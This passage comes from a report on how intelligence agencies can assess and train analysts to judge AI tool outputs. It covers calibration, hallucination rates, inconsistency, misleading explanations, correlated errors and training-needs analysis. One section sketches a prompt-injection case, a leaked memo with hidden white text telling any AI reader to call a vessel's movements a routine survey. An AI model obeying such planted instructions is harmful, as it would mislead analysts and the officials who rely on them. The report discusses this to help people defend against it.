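The most obvious version of the problem in language models is that they lack recent news. A model that answers from memory may name a defence minister who has since left office. Less obviously, a model may answer a familiar question instead of the one it was given. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model solved the well-known form of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. In intelligence work, a model might summarise a naval exercise as the usual autumn one and omit the single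 new feature, a cable-laying ship. This weakness matters more to analysts than to most users because, as Ellison points out, intelligence often concerns events with no close precedent.

The analyst needs to ask what has changed in the target's behaviour or in how the agency collects since the training data ended, and whether anyone has tested the tool since then.

### Confidence that does not match accuracy

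Many classifiers give each result a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if somebody has checked past results on similar material and found that nine in ten of those scored 0.9 were correct.

A change in the base rate can also break this match. Suppose the developers trained the account classifier on equal numbers of hostile and innocent accounts, and nine in ten of the accounts scoring 0.9 were hostile. That score is then nine times as common among hostile accounts as among innocent ones, say 9% against 1%. In the set of 100,000, 90 hostile accounts and 990 innocent ones would receive it. An account scoring 0.9 now has about an 8% chance of being hostile, although the software has not changed.

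Language models generate expressions of confidence by the same process as the rest of their text. Kelly and colleagues measured how often models hedged on questions they failed. Anthropic's models did so in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%, so a confident tone does not mean the same thing across suppliers. The study did not measure how often correct answers contained hedges, so even a high rate does not show that a hedge is a useful warning. Pfaff's *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* warns that analysts may give an AI assessment too much weight because it sounds authoritative.

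An analyst given a numerical score should find out what share of past results with that score proved right, on material with a similar mix of targets and non-targets. If nobody knows, the analyst can use the score to decide which results to read first, but should not translate it into "highly likely".

### Invented facts and sources

A language model generates text that fits what came before. It can therefore produce a plausible name, date or reference whether or not it has learned the right one. If an analyst asks who commands an obscure coastal radar unit, the answer will look the same whether the colonel it names is real or made up.

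Models differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, contains factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and science. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and admissions of ignorance. In November, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (at its medium reasoning setting) share the lowest rate, 4%.

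The 59% is a share of the questions that the model failed to get right, and is easily misread as the share of its answers that are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. That is more than half of the 21% that it failed to get right, so its guessing rate is also high, even though only about one in eight of the answers it gave was wrong. A low guessing rate doesn't indicate knowledge. The third-lowest, 8%, belongs to a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, and a model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible rate.

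The test measures recall of facts, but an analyst whose tool summarises reports needs to know how often the summaries misstate the reports.

False references have already reached official documents. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) describes a threat report from the EU's cybersecurity agency in which outside researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492. South Africa's government withdrew a draft AI policy after journalists found that at least six of its 67 academic citations did not exist. Outsiders could check these references because the documents were public. A classified assessment has far fewer readers, and most of them have no time to check its footnotes.

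An analyst should be able to open the source cited for a sentence and confirm that it supports the sentence. Confirming support takes longer than opening the source. Software can detect a reference that doesn't exist, but it will miss a real report that doesn't quite support the sentence.

### Answers that vary with wording or repetition

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A small change in the question's wording can also make a different answer more likely. Kelly and colleagues at Google measured both effects. They used 136 simple questions, each with three variants that kept the same logic, and gave 18 models all 544 prompts six times.

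On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. These rates do not apply to everyday work, because the researchers chose only prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had already failed.

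If errors were spread evenly across prompts and independent of each other, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular prompts. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries. Repeating the question would never expose those errors, but rewording it might, since among the 12 best models, most of the questions that caused any trouble did so in only one of their four versions.

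Errors in visual perception accounted for about 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounting and misjudged positions were the largest causes. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Suppose an analyst asks a model how many patrol boats are at a naval berth, and the model reports seven instead of eight because two overlap in the image. The analyst may not check the count, because seven is plausible.

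People and models have trouble with different tasks. Volunteers had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, and very little with counting objects or reading text in images. Looking at the photograph is therefore a quick and effective check, while redoing the model's logic by hand may add more errors than it removes. When an answer matters, the analyst should check whether it stays the same when the question is reworded and, for an image, whether it matches what a person can see.

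### Explanations that do not show how an output arose

An explanation of a model's output is itself another output, and it may not describe how the first was calculated. For classifiers, a separate program often estimates which features mattered most. Hughes and colleagues mention two such methods, LIME and SHAP, as ways to help people understand a system. LIME fits a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case, so the analyst sees a description of the simpler model.

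A language model writes its explanations the same way it writes everything else. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Small models produced most of these failures, so the fault may become rare, but it shows that sound written reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. A model can also give a plausible reason for an answer it reached some other way.

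Suppose the account classifier flags a user and the explanation highlights posts made during office hours in the hostile state's capital. The classifier may actually have relied mostly on the user's language, because most of the hostile accounts in the training data used it. An analyst who accepts the explanation will think the tool has found evidence of shift work, even if it mostly flags people who speak that language.

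Someone with access to the tool can test an explanation by changing the factor it cites and checking whether the output changes. If the explanation cites an account's posting times, for example, they can alter those times, leave everything else the same, and run the account again. If the score barely moves, the explanation is wrong. An analyst without that access should treat the explanation as a lead to investigate, not as evidence.

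### Several tools that repeat one error

Analysts learn early to count three reports from the same source as one. AI tools can create the same false corroboration in two ways.

AI models may work in a chain. If transcription software mishears "survey" as "sever" in an intercepted call about a cable, the translation, the summary and the threat score will all contain the error. The analyst sees several outputs that agree, but they all depend on the same transcription. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate or interact in unforeseen ways when models process each other's outputs.

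Different tools can also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from three rival companies on four versions of a spatial reasoning problem, and 15 of them failed the same version. The 18 models gave wrong answers on 78 of 108 tries at that version, but on only 11 tries at the other three versions combined. A majority vote among the models would have given the wrong answer to the version that most of them failed.

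In the account example, suppose a second classifier, also with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, checks the 5,850 accounts that the first one flagged. If its errors are independent of the first's, it will flag 810 of the hostile accounts and about 248 of the innocent ones, and precision will rise from 15% to 77%. If instead the two classifiers learned from similar examples, and the second repeats half of the first's false alarms, it will flag 2,475 innocent accounts. If it still flags 810 hostile ones, precision will reach only 25%, though the analyst can still write that two systems agree.

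Before counting agreement between AI tools as support, the analyst should check whether the tools share an original recording, a supplier, training data or an earlier processing step. Corroboration from a human source or a document that never passed through any of these tools is much stronger.

### Material planted to deceive

An adversary that knows or guesses that an agency uses AI can target the software as well as the analyst. It can adjust its accounts until they resemble innocent ones. It can publish false material where collectors, or the developers of a language model, are likely to pick it up. It can also hide instructions inside a document, which a language model may follow because it receives the document and the user's request as one stream of text.

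For example, a hostile service might leak a genuine-looking port memo that contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI system reading it to describe a vessel's movements as a routine survey. Neither a person reading the memo nor an analyst reading only the AI's summary would notice anything odd.

Deception also undermines the other figures in this section. A false-alarm rate or a recall of 90% describes how a tool performed on test cases. An opponent will look for cases in which the tool fails and produce more of them. So an analyst should ask who could have put the material where the agency found it, and whether they would gain from the tool's interpretation of it. If the answers are worrying, somebody should read the original.

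The literature on training analysts contains little about outputs falsified to deceive. Ellison mentions them only briefly, so course designers will need help from the agency's own security and counterintelligence staff.

### Limits that last and limits of one version

Most of these limitations have a lasting part, which a course can teach once, and a part that somebody has to measure again whenever the model changes.

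| Limitation | What is likely to last | What to measure for each version |
|---|---|---|
| Rare targets | If the target is rare enough, false alarms outnumber finds | Recall and false-alarm rate |
| Changed material | Learned patterns go out of date | End date of the training data; current error rates |
| Stated confidence | A score needs comparing with results | Share of results that prove right at each score |
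| Invented facts | Fluent text can be false | Guessing rate; accuracy of citations and summaries |
| Varying answers | Uncertain: the best models are already very consistent on text | Consistency when users repeat or reword a question |
| Explanations | The explanation is a separate output | Whether the output changes when the cited factor does |
| Shared errors | Tools with common data or steps can fail together | Which cases defeat several tools at once |
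| Planted material | Opponents adapt to whatever the agency uses | Resistance to known attacks |

Figures in the right-hand column go out of date quickly. George cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, invented about one in five of its citations. Teaching that number would mislead analysts about the tools they have now. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model. Seven months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but Artificial Analysis had changed the questions in between, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much the models improved.

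A model's performance depends on its settings as well as its version. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose from 63% to 80.5%. The same change added only three points on visual tasks. An agency that lowers the setting to save money may therefore reintroduce errors that its analysts have learned not to expect.

Newer models can also be worse at some tasks. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. For an analyst who relies on summaries, such omissions could matter more than any gain in general ability, and only a new test on the agency's own material would reveal them.

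## Finding the skills gap with a training-needs analysis

An agency may know the limits of its AI tools without knowing which of those limits its staff overlook. Some analysts may already check every summary against its sources, while others may not know that the tool drops caveats. A training-needs analysis compares what a job requires with what the people in it can do, to determine what training, if any, would close the gap. The CETaS study called for one covering British all-source analysts.

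The UK armed forces have an established method, the Defence Systems Approach to Training. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Individual Training* (2024), a volume of the JSP 822 policy, sets out its steps. This version dates from February 2024, and the update history in the ministry's *Defence direction and guidance for training and education (JSP 822)* (2025) lists no later change up to November 2025. The policy governs defence training, but a civilian assessment body could use the method too. A training-needs analysis may involve a single interview or take several months, and the Defence Academy's *Training needs analysis* describes a five-day course in how to do one.

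The policy requires the analysis to stop if something other than training would meet the need more cheaply. The alternatives it lists are revised procedures, changes to management and supervision, different selection of staff, new equipment, incentives and an information campaign.

### Setting the scope

The owner of the requirement chairs a steering group, which for AI should include working analysts, someone who tests the tools and a security officer. The group agrees which staff and tools to cover, by when, and what it cannot change. It estimates how many people may need training and what they already know. It also keeps a register of assumptions, such as "the summariser will still run on the same model in June", because analysis of emerging technology involves a lot of guesswork.

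That assumption would seldom be safe at the Pentagon. In a strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now also calls itself, orders its digital and AI office to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. Staff could be using a different model by the end of a four-month needs analysis. The group should therefore define the scope by task, such as checking a summary against its sources, and set aside money to repeat the measurements when the model changes.

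### Roles and their AI tasks

The Ministry of Defence analyses roles separately because one person may hold several. Its example is a navy caterer who also fights fires and gives first aid aboard ship. An intelligence analyst may likewise commission a model run on Monday, interpret the output on Tuesday and brief an official on Wednesday. Six roles cover most of what people do with AI between a tool and a decision:

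| Role | Typical holder | Example of an AI-related task |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Analyst or manager who requests a tool or a model run | Decide whether the tool suits the question |
| Operate | Data scientist or collection officer | Run the tool and pass on its error rates with the output |
| Interpret | All-source analyst | Decide whether to accept, check or reject an output |
| Review | Senior analyst who approves drafts | Find a judgement that depends on an unchecked output |
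| Brief | Briefer, or a private secretary who handles a minister's papers | Keep the warning about the tool when shortening the text |
| Decide | Minister, senior official or commander | Ask how well the tool works before acting on a load-bearing output |

The training analysts then break each role into tasks and sub-tasks. For each one, they record how difficult, important and frequent it is, the conditions in which people do it, and anything that makes the skill fade.

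### How the Pentagon groups AI roles

The US Department of Defense's AI Education Strategy (2020) instead divided the workforce into people who lead, drive, create, embed, facilitate or employ AI. All-source analysts and most reviewers would be in the "employ" group, although finding a weak output in somebody else's draft is a different task from judging one's own.

The department has since turned to coded work roles. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Data and AI Workforce Roles*, the services were told in a January 2024 memorandum to match their posts to 11 data and AI roles. Slides from a 2026 event of the defence technology association AFCEA list these roles, which include data scientist, data steward, AI test and evaluation specialist, and AI risk and ethics specialist. The all-source analyst appears in a separate intelligence group under another office. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce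 Management* defines the data and AI workforce as those who "drive and support" data and AI capabilities, so someone whose job is to read AI outputs doesn't belong to it.

The department has struggled to count even this narrower workforce. In the defence authorisation act for 2022, Congress told the department to assess gaps in AI skills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the department could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. *DoW Digital Workforce*, by the department's digital and AI office, CDAO, sets out an aim to assign work-role codes to half the force during 2025. GAO's recommendations were still open that September. The 2026 strategy memo gave each part of the department 60 days to submit plans for AI hiring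 and talent development, but did not set role groups or learning outcomes.

The department is also working on minimum AI training for staff outside the specialist roles. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* describes a plan for basic AI literacy among all personnel. In December 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Training and Education Board was working on "very basic" requirements. Cybersecurity staff face a firmer rule. AI is now a fundamental part of their training, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026).

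Specialist roles and a universal minimum are both useful, but neither meets the needs of the people who interpret, review and brief. These people need much more than a basic course but little of what a data architect knows. An agency that adopted the American framework would have to define roles for them itself.

### Technical skill or good questions

How much technical skill an analyst needs is disputed. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison argues that analysts need to understand enough to judge whether a tool suits the question, whether its training data resembles the material at hand and what its output represents, but do not need to build or operate tools themselves.

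Ellison wants all analysts to reach this level and does not think they can leave the questions to specialists. Specialists may have a commercial or professional interest in making a tool look good, and their training is often so narrowly technical that they overlook the tool's limits.

SCSP and ASPI put more weight on technical ability. They expect AI to transform analysis within a few years and want agencies to invest in "digital acumen", by recruiting highly trained people and teaching existing staff, so that analysts can get the most out of the tools. Hughes and colleagues also expect analysts to know some statistics. In their scheme, analysts receive figures such as precision and recall at several thresholds, reduce them to a measure of accuracy and a measure of consistency, and combine these into one confidence rating.

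The main question is whether someone without technical knowledge can judge the answers as well as ask the questions. An analyst may sensibly ask whether a ship classifier works in the North Sea and be told that it has "95% accuracy on held-out data". This tells the analyst very little unless they know both what the held-out data contained and how rare the target was. To judge the answer, they need to understand test results and base rates, and learning to program would be a slow way to acquire that knowledge.

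Ellison seems closer to right about analysts who interpret outputs, provided they are numerate enough to understand the answers to their questions. Analysts who operate the tools need technical skill to do their work. If analysts come to manage teams of AI agents, as the CIA expects, they will be operators too and will need that skill. An agency can collect its own evidence by comparing how many AI errors are caught by analysts who can program and by those who can't. If the programmers catch no more, a lack of programming skill is probably not why the others miss errors.

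### Writing a standard for each task

"Understands the limitations of AI" is not a standard, because nobody can observe whether a person meets it. The Ministry of Defence requires three things: what the person does, under what conditions, and how well. For an analyst who interprets machine summaries, this could be:

*Given a summary of ten intercepts, the originals and 30 minutes, identify at least 80% of the statements that the originals do not support, and accept at least 85% of those that they do.*

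One way to justify the 80% figure is to work backwards from the error rate the agency can tolerate. Suppose five summaries in every 100 contain an error, and reviewers catch half of whatever analysts miss. If analysts catch 80% of the errors, readers receive one faulty summary in every 200 on average. If analysts catch only 50%, readers receive one in every 80. Whether one in 200 is acceptable depends on what the summaries are used for, so the steering group should ask the people who will act on them.

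The other roles need standards too. A private secretary might have to cut a two-page assessment to half a page without losing any limitation that affects the main judgement. A minister won't sit a timed test, but an observer at an exercise can note whether the minister asks how the agency tested an AI tool that the main judgement depends on.

### Measuring what people can do now

One weakness of the defence method is that its gap analysis compares the standard for the role with the standards of existing training, rather than with how well people perform. If a current course has "evaluate AI outputs" among its objectives, the analysis shows no gap, even if those who took the course miss half the errors. It shows a total gap when no course exists, although some analysts may already be good at the task. The policy lists poor performance as a reason to start an analysis, so a performance test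 fits the method, but the agency has to add it.

A questionnaire that asks staff to rate their own AI literacy is an easy substitute, but people can't report errors they never noticed. An analyst who doesn't know that a summary can drop a caveat may sincerely claim to be good at checking summaries. Self-ratings also usually cover AI in general rather than the one task and tool that the standard covers. Familiarity could even skew the ratings the wrong way, since Ellison suggests that people at ease with digital technology may be more trusting and less critical of AI.

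Staff may also have reasons to misstate their skills. Admitting weakness is awkward where leaders track how much people use AI, as the Department of War has ordered. Someone who wants a week's course has a reason to understate their skills. A short survey is still the easiest way to find out which tools people use and for what.

A performance test gives analysts a mix of correct and incorrect outputs without telling them the proportion. The examiners already know which outputs are correct. The correct outputs matter as much as the errors, because an analyst who rejects everything would get full marks on a test made only of errors but would be useless at work. Under the pair of standards above, this analyst fails for accepting 0% of the correct outputs, and an analyst who accepts everything fails for catching 0% of the errors.

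Examiners could build such a test as follows:

1. Run the agency's current tool on old material for which the answers are now known, and keep its real mistakes. Write artificial errors only for important kinds that the sample happens not to contain.
2. Ask two or three experts with plenty of time to look for the errors. If none of them can find one, drop it, because no training would help an analyst find it either.
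3. Include omissions as well as false statements. For example, one summary could leave out the only report that contradicts its conclusion.
4. Give analysts the software, source access and time that they have at work.
5. Test people one at a time. In the CETaS exercise, according to Hughes and colleagues, participants with technical expertise led the conversation and others were left out of parts of it. A group's score may reveal only what its most expert member knows.
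6. Report the share of errors caught and the share of right outputs accepted as two figures.

The test will probably overstate how well people catch errors in routine work. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time would need to produce about 400 outputs to yield 20 errors, so examiners have to use a higher error rate, and people who expect errors look harder. Airport security deals with a similar problem by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage during ordinary shifts. An agency could occasionally plant an error in routine work, provided that staff know about the programme. A supervisor would also have to remove each error before the product leaves the office, because one that reached a minister would do more harm than the exercise did good.

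### An invented example: forty analysts

All figures in this example are invented. Forty analysts use a tool that translates and summarises intercepted calls. Each analyst examines 40 outputs, 20 of which contain an error. They catch half of the errors, but the standard is 80%.

A gap of 30 points can have several causes, and not all of them call for a course. Analysts may lack skill, time, access to the originals, permission to challenge the tool, or information about where it fails. The examiners can test each cause by changing one condition and measuring again. To test whether analysts lack information, they give them a second set of 40 outputs and a page showing the tool's error rates by type of material. The tool gets dates and ship names right almost every time, but in one dialect it mistranslates one negative in six.

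| | First test | With error rates | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Right outputs accepted | 90% | 90% | 85% |

So a lack of information accounted for 25 of the 30 points, which leaves five for training to address. The second row shows that the page didn't just make people suspicious. If acceptance of right outputs had fallen to 60%, much of the improvement could have come from rejecting more of everything. Practice doesn't seem to explain the gain either, because ten other analysts take both tests without the page and catch 50% each time.

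The analysts' problem lies largely with whoever operates the tool, who had the error rates, or could have measured them, and didn't pass them on. The remedy is to print the rates beside each output and update them whenever the model changes. A course teaching the same rates might well have raised the score too, but it would have seemed successful only until the next model made those rates wrong.

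The remaining five-point gap needs a closer look before anyone schedules training. An average of 75% could mean that all forty analysts are slightly below the standard, or that thirty catch 85% and ten catch 45%, in which case thirty need no training and ten need a lot. If scores are that uneven and the forty are a random sample of a larger workforce, the average also has a margin of error of nearly six points either way, which is more than the remaining gap.

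Individual results are even less reliable. An analyst who catches 80% of errors in the long run would catch fewer than 16 out of 20 about 37% of the time. The agency can therefore use the test to decide what to teach and roughly whom to teach first, but should not use it as a pass-or-fail examination that affects anyone's career.

### Ranking the gaps and comparing options

An agency will usually find more gaps than it can close. Difficulty, importance and frequency give a first ranking, but frequency can mislead. Analysts may check summaries every day but judge only twice a year whether a classifier suits an unfamiliar region. Ranking by frequency would put the second task last, although a mistake there could undermine every later warning about that region, and people forget skills they seldom use. An agency would do better to rank gaps by the harm the missed errors would do, after allowing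 for what reviewers are likely to catch.

The Ministry of Defence then compares each option with a baseline. The criteria are how far it meets the requirement, its cost over its whole life, how soon it could start, the demand on trainers, the risk and how easily it fits with other training. For the invented analysts, assuming the uneven split, the comparison might begin like this:

| Option | Staff days in the first year | Errors caught |
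|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 50% |
| Error rates beside each output | 20 | 75% |
| Error rates, plus a day's practice for the ten weakest | 30, plus instructors | 80%, if practice lifts the ten from 45% to 65% |
| Two-day course for all forty, without error rates | 80, plus instructors | Unknown |

The second option has the strongest case because the examiners have already tested its effect, while the third depends on a guess about what a day's practice can achieve. The agency could reasonably choose the second and accept 75%. Defence policy allows this but requires a written statement of any gap that training leaves open, with the reasons and consequences. Here, the agency would use the statement to warn reviewers that a quarter of the errors still reach them.

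### How the analysis goes wrong

Testing only volunteers is probably the easiest mistake to make. People who offer to take a test on AI tend to be already interested in it. Suppose that 12 of the 40 people in the invented example volunteer, and they catch 70% of the errors in the first test. The other 28 must then average about 41%. An agency that tested only the volunteers would report a gap of 10 points instead of 30, and might conclude that the problem wasn't worth paying to fix. Testing everybody, or a random sample given time off to take part, avoids this.

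Some analyses start from a course that the agency has already bought. The questions then follow the syllabus, and since few people know everything in it, the results show a need for the course. If the course covers how neural networks learn, the survey will find that analysts can't explain this, but it won't ask whether they check translations. The *NTED UTNA Directive* (2019) from FEMA, the US emergency management agency, requires the needs assessment to come first. Only designated leaders may approve a new course, and they must have a completed needs assessment to do so. The same rule applies to keeping, suspending or retiring an existing course.

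A training-needs analysis can easily leave out reviewers and private offices, because neither group thinks of itself as using AI. The 80% standard for analysts assumed that reviewers catch half of the errors analysts miss. But a reviewer who sees only a polished draft, without the originals or any marking of which sentences a model wrote, may catch almost none. The share of errors that reach the reader then rises from 10% to 20%, even if every analyst meets the standard. Later, the private office can undo good work by cutting a warning about the tool.

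Classified tools cause the most practical difficulty. An outside contractor without clearance can only test people on a public chatbot, which may run on a newer model than the one inside the agency and make different mistakes. Analysts could do well on that test and still miss the faults of the tool they use every day. Examiners therefore need clearance and access to the version analysts use. Where a tool is so sensitive that few people are allowed to know it exists, the team that operates it can run its own part of the test and pass only the scores to the steering group. Examiners can use unclassified practice material if they run it through the classified tool, because analysts will then see the mistakes they meet at work.

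## Which teaching methods improve reliance on AI

A good teaching method gets analysts to reject more of an AI tool's wrong outputs without rejecting more of its right ones. Many methods fail because they make people more suspicious of every output, or more confident in every output. Most of the experiments used school pupils, doctors or members of the public. The only one that trained working intelligence analysts did not involve AI, but its result is still relevant to planning a course on AI's limits.

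### A course that made analysts less confident

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The online course takes three to four hours and aims to match people's confidence to their accuracy. In one of its two main techniques, people choose whether to bet on their answer or on a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence, with a $1,000 prize either way. They should lower their confidence if they prefer the wheel and raise it if they prefer to bet on their answer. In the other, called a premortem, they assume that their answer is wrong and think of reasons why. They also take six practice tests and see their results after each.

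The analysts answered 40 questions about city populations about a week before the course and again a couple of days after it. Half were true-or-false questions, such as whether New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020, and the analysts rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. For the other half, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

Before the course, far fewer than 90% of the ranges contained the right figure, so the analysts were overconfident. Afterwards they did much better. On the true-or-false statements, they were underconfident before the course, with 80% of answers right and average confidence below that. After the course, 76% of their answers were right, but their confidence had fallen by more than their accuracy, so they were even more underconfident.

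Across both tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final average is small because two errors in opposite directions nearly cancel out. The paper's figures imply that after the course the analysts were still overconfident about ranges by roughly 14 points or more and underconfident about statements by at least 12.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered analysts' confidence generally and did not improve their sense of when they were right. If it had improved that sense, their confidence in the true-or-false answers should have risen. Analysts who improved on one task were also no more likely to improve on the other. The course materials may have contributed to the general drop in confidence, because trainees hear repeatedly that most people are overconfident and learn to start with extremely wide ranges.

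The study had no control group, so practice or the passage of a week could account for some of the change. The second test came too soon to show whether any effects lasted, and estimating city populations is very different from intelligence work. The study also compared average confidence with average accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of whether analysts could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The main finding still matters for course design, because a test with ranges alone would have made the course look like a great success. Underconfidence may also be the more common problem among analysts. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 real forecasts by Canadian analysts, which were underconfident overall.

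### General warnings about AI

A course on AI's flaws could fail in the same way. Its material is mostly examples of AI being wrong, so the simplest lesson to draw is to rely on AI less. That lesson helps people who accept too many of AI's outputs, but it harms those who already accept too few, and it doesn't help anyone choose which outputs to doubt.

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports this pattern in a small randomised trial with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The control group read only a general introduction. Everyone then attempted eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four.

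The first two rows of this table give the trial's results. The last two show how often pupils would correctly accept or reject advice if they behaved the same way with a tool that was right 50% or 90% of the time.

| | General introduction | Text on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Right choices, tool right 50% of the time | 62.5% | 57.2% |
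| Right choices, tool right 90% of the time | 77.2% | 62.0% |

The seven-point gain in rejecting wrong advice could easily be due to chance, while the 18-point drop in accepting right advice was statistically significant. That drop matters more when the tool is right more often. Current models are right far more than half the time, so a text like this could do considerable harm.

The trial had so few pupils that it could have missed a real fall in over-reliance. Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils for rushing through the text on limits, which removed careless readers from only one group. The pupils spent only about four minutes reading the text. They reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations.

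Telling people to be suspicious seems no better. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from a German research centre, describes two image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which the AI's advice got worse as the task went on. Urging people to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

Some short texts have worked. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which a warning that an AI's performance drops on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, and another in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. The warning named a circumstance in which the tool fails, so readers could judge when to doubt it. That may be why it worked, although the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. An equivalent warning for analysts would be "this tool mistranslates one negative in six in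 this dialect" rather than "language models make mistakes".

### Practice with a method

The best evidence that brief training can improve judgement comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, a research arm of the US intelligence community held tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how one team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its forecasters to a training module or to no training. The module took less than an hour and taught forecasters, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened, to revise their estimates when new evidence arrived, and to average independent estimates.

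Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained ones 0.38. Trained forecasters did better in all four years, by 6% to 12%, and the benefit lasted through each year's tournament of about nine months. Related analyses found that they were less overconfident and better at separating likely events from unlikely ones, so the training did more than lower their confidence.

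The forecasting module taught people how to work out an answer, while the Canadian course mostly taught them to adjust their confidence in an answer they already had. Forecasters also applied their training to dozens of real questions and could see their scores. These differences may explain why an hour of forecasting training achieved what three or four hours of calibration training did not. Experience alone did little, since untrained forecasters who returned for another year were no more accurate than newcomers. In the final year, trained forecasters were most accurate when they reported using comparison classes (sets of similar past events). But they chose when to use them, so the method may just suit easier questions.

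The comparison is limited because the two studies measured different things. The forecasters were also keen volunteers, about two-thirds of them with some graduate education, and none had to decide whether to accept an AI's output. Chang and colleagues counted only forecasters who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, which could distort the results if training affected who dropped out. Still, comparison classes carry over well to work with AI. For example, an analyst uses one when asking how often a classifier's flags have proved right on similar material.

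*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to AI training. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They criticised some poor answers together, then practised in small groups, where they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later they worked on six science problems with a chatbot, as did a control group that had not attended the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out important information.

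| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an adequate prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Accepted an inadequate prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an inadequate prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Unlike the Estonian pupils, these pupils became more critical mainly where criticism was due. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final marks. But the evidence that their criticism was selective is weaker than the table suggests, because the workshop's effects on the two kinds of prompt did not differ statistically significantly in a direct test.

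The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Of the pupils who attended the workshop, 27 missed the test, and they may have been the less diligent ones. Spotting a weak prompt is also a different skill from spotting a wrong answer. The French workshop was longer than the Estonian trial, used different tasks and involved practice, so comparing the two cannot establish that practice made the difference. Practice is still the most plausible explanation, and it fits the older research on correcting biases. Chang and colleagues' review of that research found that simply informing people about biases was the cheapest method and the least effective.

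More hours of training do not guarantee safe use of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

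Doctors who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. All the doctors had received 20 hours of training, so the trial could not measure whether the training helped; untrained doctors might have done much worse. But the errors still lowered trained doctors' scores, so completing such a course is no reason to remove other checks.

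### A little knowledge of AI

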